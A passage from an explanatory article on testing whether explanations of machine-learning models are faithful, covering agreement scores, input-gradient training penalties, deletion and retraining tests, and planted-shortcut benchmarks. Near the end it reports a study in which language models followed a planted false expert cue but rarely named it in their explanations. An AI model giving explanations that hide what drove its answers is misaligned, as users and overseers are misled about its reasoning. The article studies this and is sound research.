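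The correlation is only partly a matter of definition, though. An explainer that drew plausible maps for 80 of the 90 correct predictions and none of the wrong ones would have high average plausibility and no misleading maps. The result suggests that the explainers did not separate right from wrong answers nearly that well. The paper cites earlier work on grading brain tumours in which the correlation between plausibility and the probability of the correct label was only about 0.3 to 0.4. *VisFIS* (2022), a study of models that answer questions about images, found that accuracy rose with plausibility when the explanations were highly faithful, but that the link was weaker or absent when they were unfaithful.

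This definition of "misleading" also leaves out faithfulness. A map that highlights the tumour counts as misleading if the network used the tumour but got its grade wrong, even though the map is accurate. If the network instead got the grade right by using a mark left by the scanner, the same map would not count as misleading, although it would hide a serious fault.

The 16 explainers also differed in faithfulness, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. It reports the same tendency among five explainers that it rates as similarly faithful, but five are too few for a useful statistical test. Two of the five are guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which failed the weight-randomisation test on other networks. A high score on one task also does not reliably predict a high score on another. The average plausibility of twelve explainers on the brain scans correlated only moderately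 with their average on knee scans.

Text generators face the same problem when researchers train them to reproduce human-written explanations. The training rewards the generator for matching what a person would write about the case, and that person has usually never seen the model. *CAuSE* (2025) presents a method for explaining classifiers that take images and text, and scores its explanations against human-written ones with BLEU and with BERTScore, which compares meaning instead of exact words. The paper accepts that a faithful explanation may score lower on both, since the classifier may not reason as people do. Another generator in its comparison got higher plausibility scores, which the paper describes as a trade-off. But one of its main measures of faithfulness is how well the explainer's predictions match the classifier's. This measures fidelity, which doesn't establish faithfulness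 because two systems can make the same predictions for different reasons.

### Changing the model while the explainer stays fixed

People can also use prior knowledge to correct the model itself. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, start from the premise that if explanations describe a model faithfully, forcing them to fit expert knowledge should make the model fit it too. Their explainer is the input gradient. An annotator marks the features that should not matter, and training minimises

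$$L=L_{\text{right answers}}+L_{\text{right reasons}}+\lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first two terms are

$$L_{\text{right answers}}=-\sum_{n,k}y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}$$

$$L_{\text{right reasons}}=\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}A_{nd}\left(\frac{\partial s_n}{\partial x_{nd}}\right)^2\quad\text{with}\quad s_n=\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}$$

Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 if case $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to that class. Feature $d$ has value $x_{nd}$ in case $n$, and $A_{nd}$ is 1 if the annotator marked it as irrelevant in that case and 0 otherwise. The last term of $L$ is a standard penalty on large weights $\theta$. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients on irrelevant features instead of enlarging them on relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be, and a small one can be correct when the model is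 confident.

With two classes, the derivative of $s_n$ is $(1-2p)\,\partial z/\partial x$, where $z$ is the model's score before conversion to a probability $p$. If a linear model gives the hospital tag a weight of 2 and $p=0.9$, the derivative is $-0.8\times 2=-1.6$, and the penalty adds $2.56\lambda_1$ to the loss. If training halves the weight and $p$ stays the same, the penalty falls to $0.64\lambda_1$. But at $p=0.5$, the penalty is zero however large the weight is.

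To test the method, Ross and colleagues used data in which a shortcut worked during training but failed afterwards. In Decoy MNIST, each image of a handwritten digit had a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training and only 55% on the test. When the annotations marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as that network achieved on normal digits.

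In their other example, they joined measurements of iris flowers to measurements of breast tumours, so that either set could predict the label. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test data. When they penalised those measurements during training, accuracy was almost the same with and without them.

These are small networks with artificial shortcuts, but the results show that the penalty changed what the models relied on. However, the annotator needed to know which features to penalise. When nobody knows, Ross and colleagues suggest training a model, penalising the features with the largest gradients, and training another, so that an expert can choose between models that work for different reasons. On Decoy MNIST, the second model already matched the normal accuracy, but some later ones went back to using the squares.

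Engineers usually set values like $\lambda_1$ by accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, the most accurate setting may leave the model using it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms are about the same size.

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) places this loss among several methods that feed users' corrections of explanations back into training. Related penalties use other explainers or other kinds of knowledge. An *attribution prior* penalises attributions that break a general expectation, for instance that neighbouring pixels should have similar importance. A *contextual decomposition penalty* separates the contribution of a chosen group of features to the network's output from that of everything else, and penalises the group's contribution if it should not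 matter. This is useful when a shortcut consists of several pixels or words acting together.

None of this is evidence that the explainer is any good. The input gradient is the same calculation before and after training. In Decoy MNIST, it was most useful when it marked the grey squares the network was using, but it would have scored poorly on agreement then. A clinical study, *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025), found that the choice of training data affects agreement. Experts' rationales alone were not enough, but adding them to full medical reports in the training data made the models' explanations more plausible. Adding more ordinary reports instead produced statistically similar plausibility.

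The effect on accuracy varies. *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (2025) found that supervision made attention maps more plausible without reducing accuracy. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) did find a loss of accuracy, but it trained only the last layer of each classifier, which may have left little room to learn different features. A loss of accuracy is also hard to interpret by itself, because a model that stops using a shortcut should do slightly worse on test data that contain it.

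A model that uses better evidence should have an advantage when the test topics differ from the training topics. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, trained four small language models on six datasets, penalizing attention that departed from human rationales. BERT did better on arguments about new topics, but results were inconsistent across tasks and models. The earlier studies they review also had mixed results. One found accuracy gains of 0.4% to 3%, while another found no reliable improvement on new domains.

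### Telling a changed model from a changed map

To find out whether retraining has changed the bone-age model, the engineer can run it before and after retraining on pairs of images that are identical except for the tag. If removing the tag changed 85% of the answers before retraining and changes 5% afterward, the model now relies on the tag less, but if it still changes 85%, retraining has changed only the map. Ross and colleagues' tests work in the same way, because scrambling the shade of the grey square worsens a model's performance only if the model uses that shade.

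She cannot replace this test with a second look at the map, because maps can be made to look right while the model behaves exactly as before. This can also happen by accident. Suppose a tag adds 3 points to the score for "pre-puberty" once its brightness passes 0.5, and extra brightness has no further effect. At full brightness the gradient on the tag is zero, so the penalty is zero and the map does not highlight the tag, but removing the tag still lowers the score by 3 points. Ross and colleagues mention a milder version of this weakness, that input gradients can be zero far from the class boundary.

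*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that raise the same question about attention. One of the models it compares is an older recurrent network, trained on HateXplain with and without human rationales to guide its attention. Guidance raised the F1 between the network's attention and the rationales from 0.369 to 0.506. When LIME was used to explain the same two networks, F1 rose only from 0.386 to 0.407. If the guided network relied much more on the words that people marked, the LIME score should have risen more, unless LIME missed the change. Much of the gain may therefore reflect a change in the attention map rather than in which words the network relies on.

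Their own method, Supervised Rational Attention, trains a single attention head in BERT to match the rationales. BERT has 144 heads, and the method doesn't constrain what the others attend to. The results were similar whichever head they trained in the later layers. This suggests that a head can learn to match the rationales without the rest of the model changing much. To settle this, someone would have to alter the words in the rationales and the other words in turn, and compare the effects before and after training.

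The distinction also helps with the objection that plausibility serves persuasion, which is why Jacovi and Goldberg call pursuing it in AI explanations an ethical issue. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* discusses this objection but still trains for plausibility, on the grounds that a model with more plausible reasoning may be less biased. The objection is strongest when someone adjusts only the explainer. It is weaker when the model has stopped using the tag, because a map without the tag is then both more plausible and accurate.

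### Changing both

Some systems learn to make predictions and select the supporting words at the same time. *UNIREX* (2021) trains the selector for both faithfulness and plausibility, with adjustable weights that can in principle balance the two. It needs human rationales for at least a small part of the data. If such a system's agreement score rises, the classifier may be using better words, the selector may be choosing words that look more plausible, or both.

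When a language model explains its own answers, the same weights produce the answer and the explanation, so training it on human-written explanations may change its answers as well as how it justifies them. Human explanations are also a more convenient training target than faithfulness, since researchers can collect them once and reuse them for every model. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that faithfulness has no fixed set of correct answers. Whether an explanation is faithful depends on how the particular model's decisions change when someone intervenes, so researchers cannot keep reusing examples prepared in advance as training changes the model.

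*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) constructs explanations meant to be faithful to Tulu-2, a family of models built on Llama 2, and trains the models on them as an approximate answer key. On 1,000 examples from a sentiment dataset, the constructed explanations scored higher for faithfulness than the models' original ones. Training changes the models, so this advantage could shrink as training continues, and the faithfulness of the new explanations needs to be measured again.

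### Whether agreement and faithfulness rise together

Eilertsen and colleagues measured both faithfulness and agreement with human explanations. Their abstract describes the explanations from Supervised Rational Attention (SRA) as more faithful and closer to human ones, but the figures are less clear. *Comprehensiveness* is how much the model's confidence falls without the highlighted words, so higher is better. *Sufficiency* is how much it falls when only those words remain, so lower is better. The agreement score here is an F1 that counts a match only when the overlap exceeds 0.5.

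| Model | Explainer | Agreement | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Attention | 0.130 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT with SRA | Attention | 0.539 | 0.417 | −0.013 |
| BERT with an earlier form of rationale training | Attention | 0.120 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.118 | 0.436 | 0.008 |
| BERT with an earlier form of rationale training | LIME | 0.112 | 0.500 | 0.004 |

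With SRA, agreement quadrupled, but one measure of faithfulness improved and the other got slightly worse. With LIME, the earlier training improved both measures of faithfulness while agreement fell a little. So agreement was a poor guide to faithfulness in this comparison. The model also changes from row to row, and if a model depends more heavily on a few words, its confidence will drop more when they are removed, even if the explainer is no better.

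*REFER* (2023), which also trains a classifier and a word selector together, tested different weights for each aim on a dataset of common-sense questions. Plausibility and faithfulness were slightly inversely correlated, although the system was fairly stable across the settings. Using half of the human annotations gave about the same plausibility as using all of them, and more human supervision reduced task performance.

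Comparisons between existing systems, however, suggest that better systems can be both more plausible and more faithful. In *LExT* (2025), which tested language models on medical questions, Llama and Gemma did well on both measures, while Phi 3.5 and Meditron did badly on both. MMed-Llama3 and BioMistral wrote highly plausible explanations but did poorly on faithfulness, BioMistral especially. Kamp and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which feature attributions were more faithful than models' own written explanations and also closer to human rationales. These comparisons do not show how training a system to give more plausible explanations would affect their faithfulness.

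The limit on a fixed model helps explain the mixed results. When the bone-age model uses the bones on 60% of images, agreement and faithfulness can rise together until the explainer marks the bones on 60%. Beyond that, more agreement means less faithfulness. If retraining gets the model to use the bones on 90% of images, a faithful explainer can agree with the radiologist on 90%. The faithfulness of an explainer that already marked the bones on every image would also rise, from 60% to 90%, even though its maps and agreement score stayed the same.

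## Testing faithfulness without using prior knowledge

An engineer can test a saliency map for the bone-age model without a radiologist. If the map marks the growth plates, she can cover them on the radiograph, run the model again and see how far the score for "pre-puberty" falls. Most faithfulness tests likewise treat the explanation as a prediction of how the output will change when the input changes, and compare that prediction with the actual change.

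### Changing the input and running the model again

Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for the answer it gave on input $x$, and let $R$ be the features that the explanation picks out. Write $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input without those features and $x^{R}$ for the input with only those features. *ERASER* (2019), the paper behind the benchmark of human rationales, proposed the two scores that Eilertsen and colleagues reported:

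$$\text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

Comprehensiveness tests whether the model's answer depended on the chosen features, and sufficiency tests whether those features were enough to produce it. Researchers can average each measure over several cut-offs, such as the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

A *deletion curve* follows the score as more and more features disappear. Researchers call the image version *pixel flipping*:

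1. Rank the pixels or regions by the explainer's numbers, highest first.
2. Replace the first with a neutral or random value and record the model's score for its original answer.
3. Replace the next one as well, and continue for $L$ steps.
4. Average the drops in the score.

If $x_k$ is the input after $k$ replacements, the result is the area over the perturbation curve:

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[s(x)-s(x_k)\big]$$

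Suppose three features add 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 to a score of 0.95. Removing them in that order gives cumulative drops of 0, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70, which average 0.425. The reverse order averages 0.275, so the first ranking scores higher. Researchers still use curves of such drops for language models. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) applies two versions to Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

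*Infidelity* tests the explainer's numbers as well as their order. If $\phi$ is the list of attributions and $I$ is a random change subtracted from the input, then

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The term $\phi^{\top}I$ is the drop that the attributions predict. If an explainer gives sneezing 0.3 and headache 0.2, it predicts a drop of 0.5 when both symptoms disappear from the record. If the score actually drops by 0.6, the squared error is 0.01. Lower infidelity is better.

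### One explanation with the best score and the worst

Suppose a model scores a review 0.95 for "positive" if the review contains word A or word B, and 0.05 if it contains neither. One review contains A, B and an irrelevant word C.

| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0 | 0 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0.90 |
| {C} | 0.90 | 0 |

The explanation {A} gets the best possible sufficiency score, because A alone keeps the output at 0.95. It also gets the worst comprehensiveness score, the same as the irrelevant word, because B keeps the output at 0.95 when A is removed. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the same flaw in deletion tests, where whichever of the two words is removed first looks useless.

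Infidelity depends on which changes the researcher tries. If she removes A and B one at a time, attributing zero to both gives no error. If she always removes them together, attributing zero to both gives a squared error of 0.81, while attributing 0.45 to each gives no error.

These measurements are all correct, but the explanation {A} is ambiguous on its own. It could mean that A was enough for this answer, which is true, or that this answer needed A, which is false.

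In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that three of these criteria can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their model has four features and a score of 20 when all are present. Removing one lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three attributions, using the top two features of each to measure sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

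| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different attribution does best on each criterion. The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of changing any single feature, but its top two features produce almost none of the score without the other two.

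The proof shows that such reversals are possible but doesn't show how often they happen. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, the new method beat a simpler one in all 40 comparisons on two of the datasets, whichever of the two deletion metrics was used. But the metrics are closely related, so their agreement is weak evidence that other tests would agree.

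*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP, which divides a model's output among its features by averaging each feature's effect over many combinations of the others. The study changed the strength of 116 sparse autoencoder features inside a language model and compared the effects with SHAP's attributions. With a linear classifier, the correlation between the two was 0.26 for importance but −0.05 for direction. A developer could use the attributions to guess which features matter, but not which way each one pushes the output.

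### Choosing a test for a refused loan

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. A faithful explanation must describe the model's behaviour accurately, but this doesn't settle what a particular explanation implies about that behaviour. To complete the requirement, an evaluator has to decide which altered inputs to compare, which responses count in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues fit eight existing criteria into this scheme and argue that evaluators must justify these choices by the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves.

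When a lender refuses a loan, for example, US law requires it to give the applicant the principal reasons, and the official interpretation says that these must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. Researchers at Wells Fargo, a US bank, proposed a procedure for selecting these reasons. It starts from the profile of an approved applicant and switches the factors one by one to the refused applicant's values. It then averages each factor's effect on the predicted risk of default over every possible order of switching, and the lender gives the factors with the largest averages as its reasons.

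One choice is which approved profile to compare the applicant with. The bank's researchers illustrated the method with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for one close to the approval threshold, which the bank's procedure also allows. The applicant wants to know where she fell short of approval, and one of the regulator's examples compares applicants with people at or slightly above the pass mark.

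The other choice concerns factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Average effect over all orders | Drop if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
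| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. If the utilisation figure is a clerical error, the applicant has no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help her more than correcting either listed factor.

Ranking factors by the right-hand column would solve this problem, but it can fail when factors act jointly. If the model applies a penalty when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit, as with words A and B. Shanklin and colleagues therefore find good support for a reference profile near the threshold but leave open how to treat joint effects. They explain what a lender would have to justify, but they offer no rule for cases where the criteria conflict most sharply.

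### Inputs unlike anything in the training data

If the engineer covers the growth plates with black squares and the score drops sharply, the model may have relied on the growth plates. It may also have failed because no training image had black squares on it.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. The network it tested classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs had survived, but the first network could not use it in that unfamiliar form.

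The same effect can make a random map rank above a real explanation. Wang and Wang ran pixel flipping on the image network VGG-16 and found that the network's score at first fell faster when they masked pixels at random than when they masked them in Grad-CAM's order. Random masking scatters isolated dots over the whole image, while Grad-CAM masks one connected patch. The three explainers that did best in their comparison, including the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, also mark scattered pixels.

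To separate the effects of where the masked pixels are and how scattered they are, Wang and Wang used Grad-CAM to choose a large area and masked random pixels within it. The score fell faster than with either method alone, so both location and scatter affect the result, and a deletion curve combines them in one number. The replacement value also matters. Wang and Wang point out that nobody has justified treating any value as uninformative, and a black pixel can look like part of a dark object.

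Hooker and colleagues' remedy is RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR:

1. Run the explainer on every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top $t$% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat with several values of $t$.

For $N$ test images,

$$\text{ROAR}(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f_t(x_n^{(t)})=y_n\big]$$

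where $f_t$ is the retrained network, $x_n^{(t)}$ is the altered image and $y_n$ is its label. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Low accuracy is good for the explainer, because it means that the removed pixels carried information that the new network could not replace. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random choice. Two methods that combine many noisy maps did much better.

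Hooker and colleagues also tried artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features were informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, even under the worst possible ranking, which puts the informative features last. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the informative features began to be removed, as it should under that ranking.

But retraining replaces the model that the engineer wanted to understand. Suppose the bone-age model relies entirely on the hospital tag and the map correctly marks it. After ROAR removes the tags, a new model can learn to use the bones and be just as accurate. ROAR would then give a faithful map a low score, a flaw that Zhou and colleagues also describe. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes another weakness. The positions of the missing pixels can give the new model clues, as when a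 tag-shaped gap still identifies the hospital.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, showed that a map's ROAR score can improve without the map describing the model any better. They blurred the maps with a fixed filter that had no access to the image or the network, so the blurring could not add information about either. It still improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant of the test.

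Their comparison of two random masks suggests why. On bird photographs with half of each image removed, a retrained network was 71% accurate when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% accurate when they formed one rectangle. A network can learn to fill in scattered pixels from their neighbours, but it cannot recover a missing head. Pixel flipping without retraining therefore tends to favour scattered maps and ROAR blurred ones, so an explainer's rank can depend on the texture of its maps as much as on their accuracy.

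*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* accounts for unfamiliar inputs in its definition of faithfulness. An attribution must predict the effects of a specified family of changes within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have prepared it for those changes. This condition is sound for developers designing a new model, but few changes may meet it when someone else has already trained the model.

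A test can also be unsuitable for a particular explainer. Suppose a linear model has two features, one with a weight of 3 and a value of 0.1, and the other with a weight of 1 and a value of 2. The gradient ranks the first feature higher because the output is more sensitive to it. But deleting the first feature lowers the score by 0.3, while deleting the second lowers it by 2. The gradient therefore fails a deletion test, even though it isn't meant to measure the effect of deletion. Wang and Wang conclude that researchers should use a test only if its goal matches the explainer's.

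Users can make the same mistake. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers a class of explainers whose attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It proves that a zero attribution from such an explainer does not, in general, mean the output is insensitive to the feature.

Testing language models raises further difficulties. A model may answer from memory even after the relevant sentence has been removed. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports this limit for every method it tested on generated biographies. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, that removing a comma can change an answer, and that a model may refuse to answer a damaged prompt. An evaluator should therefore run each prompt several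 times, measure how much harmless edits change the output, and count only larger changes as evidence about the explanation.

### Planting a feature that the model must use

A planted shortcut gives the researcher a reference explanation that describes the model instead of an expert's beliefs. High agreement with that reference is then evidence of faithfulness, provided that the model uses the shortcut.

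Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, set out a protocol for text:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single word that determines the label.
2. Insert it into copies of real examples, relabel the copies to match, and add them to the training data. Make a test set in which every example contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
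4. Check that the first model uses the shortcut.
5. Run each explainer on the first model.
6. Compare its top-ranked words with the planted ones.

The fourth step makes the reference trustworthy. The models trained on mixed data scored at least 99.7% on the shortcut test sets, while those trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance, so nothing else in the text could have predicted the labels.

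The main measure is precision at $k$, where $k$ is the number of planted words, $G(x)$ is the set of those words in example $x$, and $D$ is the test set:

$$p@k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\text{top}_k(x)\cap G(x)|}{k}$$

Bastings and colleagues also report how far down the ranking a reader must go, on average, to find every planted word. They used three datasets and three shortcuts: a single word, a word that counts only if another is present, and a pair of words whose order determines the label. The table gives the range of precision over the nine combinations for BERT and for an LSTM, an older recurrent network.

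| Explainer | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, average of the vector | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, best setting | 0.47–0.99 | 0.67–1.00 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The first two rows use the same gradients, but one gives the best result for BERT and the other gives one of the worst. The difference comes from averaging the many components of each word's gradient, which lets positive and negative values cancel. A method that finds easy shortcuts can also fail on harder ones. On the LSTM, gradient times input found every single-word shortcut but scored as low as 0.35 when two words were needed together. These models are old and each result comes from a single run, so the ranking should not guide the choice of explainer for a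 current model, but the protocol can still be used to make a new ranking.

Zhou and colleagues addressed a weakness in earlier image tests that plant a feature. Even if a watermark appears on every picture of one bird species, a model can ignore it and use the bird instead. They retrained a model on an earlier dataset of dogs and birds with matching backgrounds, and found that it could be accurate using the animal alone, the background alone or both. They raise a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which compares pairs of models that should differ in how much they rely on a planted object.

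They solve this by weakening the original evidence. With two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add a feature that matches the new label. A model that ignores the added feature has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$. At $r=0.5$ the bird in the image doesn't help predict the label, so a model with 95% accuracy must be using the added feature. The score is the share of absolute attribution that falls on the region where the feature can appear. That region counts even in images without the feature, since a model may treat a missing watermark as evidence for the other class.

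Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models on images with planted watermarks, blurring, noise, or changes in brightness or hue, and 70 of the models passed 95% accuracy. A faithful map should put almost all of its attribution on the planted region, but none of the five explainers did so consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a random map. The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, and SHAP found conspicuous watermarks more easily than the faint ones that engineers most need help with.

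In another test, Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The model was more than 97% accurate, and because the labels were random, it had to be using these words. The articles made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the model's attention. A human annotator would have marked the praise and complaints about the beer. An explainer that highlighted the same words as the annotator would have scored well for plausibility but been wrong about how this model made its predictions.

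Planting a shortcut is a limited test, because an explainer that finds a watermark in a specially trained model may miss a subtler shortcut in the model a hospital uses. Zhou and colleagues recommend the test as a dry run before anyone relies on the explainer. Failing it is a strong reason to reject an explainer for that kind of shortcut, but passing only makes the explainer a candidate for use.

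### Planted cues and written explanations

Researchers can also plant a cause for a chatbot's answer and then read its explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) reviews early tests of this kind. In one, researchers reordered the options in multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer always came first. This steered models towards wrong answers, which they then justified in their explanations. In other tests, researchers cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted mistakes. If the final answer stayed the same, it probably had not depended on that reasoning. There was no agreed measure of faithfulness for such explanations at the time.

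Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, used 2,116 multiple-choice questions and placed a sentence before each one saying that an expert had concluded that a particular option was correct. The option was always wrong. He ran each question with and without the sentence and calculated

$$\text{effect}=P(\text{named option}\mid\text{cue})-P(\text{named option}\mid\text{no cue})$$

The second term is needed because models chose the named option about 22% of the time without any cue. The effect was 68.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 for Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 for Qwen3-8B. The models then had to explain their choice. In three of the four models tested for this, at most 1.8% of explanations attributed the answer to the expert. In the fourth, Qwen3-8B, 6.4% did.

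The effect is a lower bound on the share of questions for which the cue changed the answer, so a complete set of explanations should have named the cue in at least 64% of cases. The overall rate of 6.4% overstates how often Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert when it followed the cue. It mentioned the expert in only 3.1% of those cases, compared with 16.7% of cases where it did not follow the cue.

Poor detection cannot explain the gap. Eftekharizadeh checked the automatic matches by hand and searched the remaining explanations for any the matching had missed. He found 8 missed mentions among 8,464 explanations, and the 48-token limit had cut off 7 of them. But a longer limit might have produced more mentions. The models are also small, and the Qwen models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so these rates may not apply to current large systems.

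An explanation that omits the cue is incomplete, but the omission doesn't show what happened inside the model. The cue may have had no influence on the explanation, or it may have influenced the wording without being named. Eftekharizadeh looked for evidence in the models' activations. In the strongest case among the three main models, changing the activations along a direction that represented the cue had a measurable effect. But a direction fitted to scrambled cue labels produced 61% to 76% of that effect, so he left open which had happened. Mentioning the cue doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either, because a model that names the expert might be repeating a conspicuous sentence from its prompt, whether or not that sentence changed its answer.

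Researchers can check individual sentences in the same way. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, studied reports that language models wrote about the predictions of a separate dementia model. He took 307 people with complete medical records, hid some of their test results, and had the language models explain the resulting predictions. When a report said that a missing scan would change the prediction, he restored the scan and ran the dementia model again. The statement counted as correct if

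$$|f(\text{scan restored})-f(\text{scan hidden})|\ge\delta$$

where $f$ is the predicted probability of dementia and $\delta$ is a threshold set in advance. A statement that the scan would make no difference was correct if the change was smaller.

Even when the prompt listed the missing tests, only 27% to 41% of these statements were correct. Checking the statements against the dementia model and having the writer revise them raised the share that were correct to 69% for the open models and 99.9% for a proprietary one. A doctor could not have made this check by reading the reports, because "an amyloid scan would help to settle this" sounds sensible whether or not the scan would change the prediction.

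### Whether weak tests justify a return to plausibility

Someone could reasonably object that faithfulness is too uncertain to use, while agreement with an expert is at least easy to understand. Random or blurred maps can score best on faithfulness tests, and valid criteria can contradict one another. Wang and Wang themselves advise researchers not to claim faithfulness for deep networks until somebody solves the problem of ground truth.

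Anyone who uses agreement scores to learn about a model still needs faithfulness tests. What agreement shows depends on how likely the model is to use the expected evidence, and finding that out requires changing the evidence and running the model again.

The known faults of faithfulness tests are also easier to detect than those of agreement scores. Researchers found them by using random maps, blurred maps and models with planted features, and an evaluator can include the same controls in her own study. If an explainer's deletion score is no better than that of a random map with a similar amount of scatter, she can see that the score is worthless. An agreement score gives her no comparable way to detect a model that ignores the bones.

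Disagreement between the criteria does not always mean that one of them is wrong. In the example with words A and B, sufficiency and comprehensiveness both measure the model's behaviour correctly, and together they show that either word alone would have been enough. A human annotation of A and B could not have shown whether the prediction required both words, either one, or neither.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest valuing language models' explanations for helping people decide and act. This would not replace faithfulness, since they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They also suggest treating these explanations as arguments for a person to examine. That is reasonable if a doctor wants reasons for and against a diagnosis and can check each one against the patient's record, but it does not help her decide whether to trust the model on the next patient.

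Sometimes an explanation's faithfulness is unknown because no available change to the input is realistic enough to test it. But the engineer with the bone-age model can plant a tag in a copy of the training data, keep the explainers that find it, and run them on the real model. She can then alter whatever they mark to test their explanations.

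## How plausible explanations affect users' trust

People who use a model rarely test its explanations. A judge or a doctor usually sees an output and an explanation, compares the explanation with what she already knows, and decides whether to rely on the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, studied this decision with law students and a model that advises on bail.

### A bail model that uses race and gender

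US judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. Lakkaraju and Bastani used records of about 32,000 defendants whom state courts had released on bail between 1990 and 2009, with 37 features for each. They asked 47 law students which features a model should use (*desired*) and which it should leave out (*prohibited*) when predicting who will flee or reoffend. Sixteen reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions, and the rest reported some familiarity. Race and gender ranked highest among the prohibited features, while previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court ranked highest among the desired ones.

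Lakkaraju and Bastani then built the kind of model the students objected to. It used race and gender, ignored the two desired features, and was 83% accurate. It consisted of readable if-then rules, so some students could inspect the model itself.

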